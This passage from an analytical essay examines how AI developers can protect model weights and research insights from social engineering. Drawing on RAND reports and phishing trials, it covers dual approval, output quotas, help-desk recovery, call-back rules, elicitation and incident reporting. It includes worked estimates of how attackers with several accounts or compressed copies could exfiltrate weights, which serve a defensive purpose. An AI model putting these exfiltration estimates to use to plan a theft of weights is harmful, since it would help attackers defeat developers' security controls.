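Suppose a false story persuades 10% of engineers to approve a request. If two people have to approve it and each judges it independently, the story persuades both only 1% of the time. But people trust their colleagues, and if the second person accepts 80% of what the first approves, the attacker succeeds 8% of the time, not much less often than with a single approver. The second approver needs to contact the supposed requester separately and to know that refusing is part of the job.

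An attacker who controls two employees' computers or logins, as the Binance thieves did, doesn't have to persuade either of them to approve anything. For changes to the code that controls access to the weights, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours at SL4, so that an attacker with several employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight. The last unauthorised transfer at Binance came less than four hours after the first. A day's delay gives other people time to notice a change if someone reads the queue of proposed changes.

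#### Limits on copying

Limits on how much data can leave still work after an attacker has fooled everyone they needed to, because the weights are so large. RAND suggests, for example, letting approved researchers run any code they like on the weights but take out no more than one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, an attacker using one researcher's account would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to steal a one-terabyte model.

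The margin shrinks quickly if the attacker controls more accounts. RAND suggests a maximum of 50, and an attacker who controlled them all would need only 20 months. The attacker might also settle for a compressed copy. If the model stores each weight in 16 bits, a 4-bit version would be a quarter of the size and could still perform well, so 50 accounts could extract it in five months. RAND's example quota would let even a single account take 1.2% of a one-terabyte model per year, which is more than the 1% per year that RAND gives as an example of an overall ceiling.

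A limit set in software also gives attackers a reason to target whoever can raise it. At SL4, RAND calls for the limit to be built into the hardware, for instance by using cables that can carry only so much data. An impostor then can't raise the limit by persuading someone to change a setting. Some of RAND's specialists thought output limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

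### Help desks, recovery and exceptions

People lose security keys, change phones and have to repair urgent faults at night, so almost every technical defence has an authorised way round it. If the help desk will register a new key for anyone who phones with a convincing story, an attacker doesn't need the old one. This is the best argument against replacing training with technical controls, since an attacker who can't deceive the engineer can try the person who resets the engineer's login.

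Specialists told RAND that some employees have "break glass" access for emergencies or legal reasons. This access may include every relevant encryption key. These employees may work in the legal department or in DevOps, and RAND worries that some of these departments are less technical and easier to attack. A developer that trains only its model engineers could miss these employees.

At SL5, RAND would abolish recovery. If somebody loses the password or key that unlocks a copy of the weights, nobody can restore access to that copy. This removes the help desk as a target, but few developers would accept it for a model that customers are using. Most will keep some form of recovery and have to make it hard to abuse.

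The objection is correct that people remain part of the system, but that doesn't mean every employee must become good at detecting lies. A help desk handles a limited set of dangerous requests, such as replacing a key, adding a device or granting temporary access, and the employer can decide in advance what must happen before anyone grants one.

### Following a rule instead of spotting a lie

The usual rule is a call-back. An employee who receives one of these requests ends the conversation and contacts the supposed requester on a number from the staff directory, never one supplied in the message. Even a perfect imitation of a colleague's voice doesn't help an attacker if the employee calls the colleague's own phone. A call-back still fails if the attacker controls that phone. It also only confirms who is asking, so it fails if the colleague did make the request but was deceived too.

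Such a rule avoids two weaknesses of recognition training. The type of request triggers the check, so employees do not have to become suspicious first, and the rarity of attacks matters less. Genuine requests also give them regular practice. Someone who makes three call-backs a week is unlikely to forget how, although they could start treating the call as a formality.

None of the trials described so far tested a compulsory call-back, so the case for it rests mostly on this reasoning. The nearest evidence is mixed. At NIST, several people who resisted the fake invoice had looked up the sender in the staff directory. But at Twente, most of the people briefed two weeks earlier installed the caller's program despite the advice on their card holders to verify all requests. That general advice did not specify which requests needed checking or whom to call, and nothing stopped an employee from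 skipping the check.

RAND recommends enforcing security policies through software wherever possible, for example by disabling links in emails from outside the company, instead of relying on people to follow instructions. A developer could do the same for call-backs by having the help desk's system block new keys until a second employee has recorded the call. Informal checks are less dependable with remote work because, as RAND points out in the 2026 report, remote staff have fewer chances to ask a colleague whether they really sent an email.

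Compliance with a compulsory check is also much easier to measure than the ability to spot phishing, because every genuine request tests it. If a help desk handled 600 requests in a year and an audit found that staff had made the call every time, the true rate of omissions would probably be below 0.5%. Simulated phishing could never give such a precise estimate for a team of fifty. Most of the audited requests would be calm and honest, though, so the developer should also stage a few in which the caller is upset, senior and in a hurry.

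### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Limits on copying protect weights because the files are so large. They don't protect what the 2026 report calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. An employee can explain some of these in a few sentences. RAND lists 44 ways to steal them, including six that its earlier work on weights did not cover. One is elicitation, which means steering a friendly conversation so that the other person gives away more than they realise.

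Login controls don't prevent this, because the attacker never needs to log in. It may happen at a conference dinner or in an online technical forum, and the employee may enjoy the discussion and never learn that it was an attack. The 20 specialists who contributed to the RAND report gave such human approaches the highest priority. RAND adds that AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their employer wants to protect.

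A stolen training method is not a substitute for the weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. But it may improve several generations of the thief's own models.

RAND recommends training to support its main defence, compartmentalisation. At the second of its five levels for insights, this is general training about people who may be trying to steal research. The third level adds training on which information may leave each group, given when people join and repeated periodically. This second kind of training again replaces suspicion with a rule, because a researcher who knows that a certain result must stay within the team doesn't have to work out whether someone asking about it is a spy.

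Stricter levels add publication reviews, travel restrictions and, at the highest level, on-site accommodation. A company that depends on recruiting researchers may well decide that the secrets do not justify these measures. For most developers, telling people exactly what they may not discuss is a much less burdensome first step, although nobody seems to have tested how well people remember it.

### Reporting

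Staff can also help by reporting suspicious messages to the security team. In their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting emails. Employees kept using it at a steady rate, with no significant sign of fatigue. About 20% of reports of the simulated emails arrived within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour, which could be fast enough to protect colleagues who had not yet opened the message.

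Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counted as correct. Those figures appear to include reports of the simulated emails, which raised the accuracy. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, so only about 18% identified anything more dangerous. The low share mattered little in practice, because software sorted most reports and left the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to examine by hand.

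During the last five months, employees submitted 918 reports of genuine phishing, which the researchers matched to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. One alert employee could therefore have protected a hundred others. This doesn't work for a tailored message to a single engineer, because there are no similar emails to find and nobody else who could report the attack.

Lain and colleagues also concluded that thanking people for correct reports encouraged them to report more, but their comparison does not establish this. They put people in the positive-feedback group only if they had reported at least one malicious or simulated email, and moved those who had reported only legitimate emails into the comparison group. Frequent reporters have more chances to be right, so they would have ended up in the positive-feedback group even if the thanks had no effect. Acknowledging a report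 is still probably worth doing, because it takes almost no effort.

The most important reports for protecting weights come from people who have already been fooled, but these were rare. Among employees who gave up login details or enabled the hidden code and saw no training page afterwards, only 6% immediately reported the email. Most of the others probably didn't realise what they had done, so a promise not to punish them would not have been enough. A developer can teach staff to report doubts even days later, and to mention a strange job interview or phone call as readily as an email. It also has to set its copying limits and approval rules on the assumption that most victims will stay silent.
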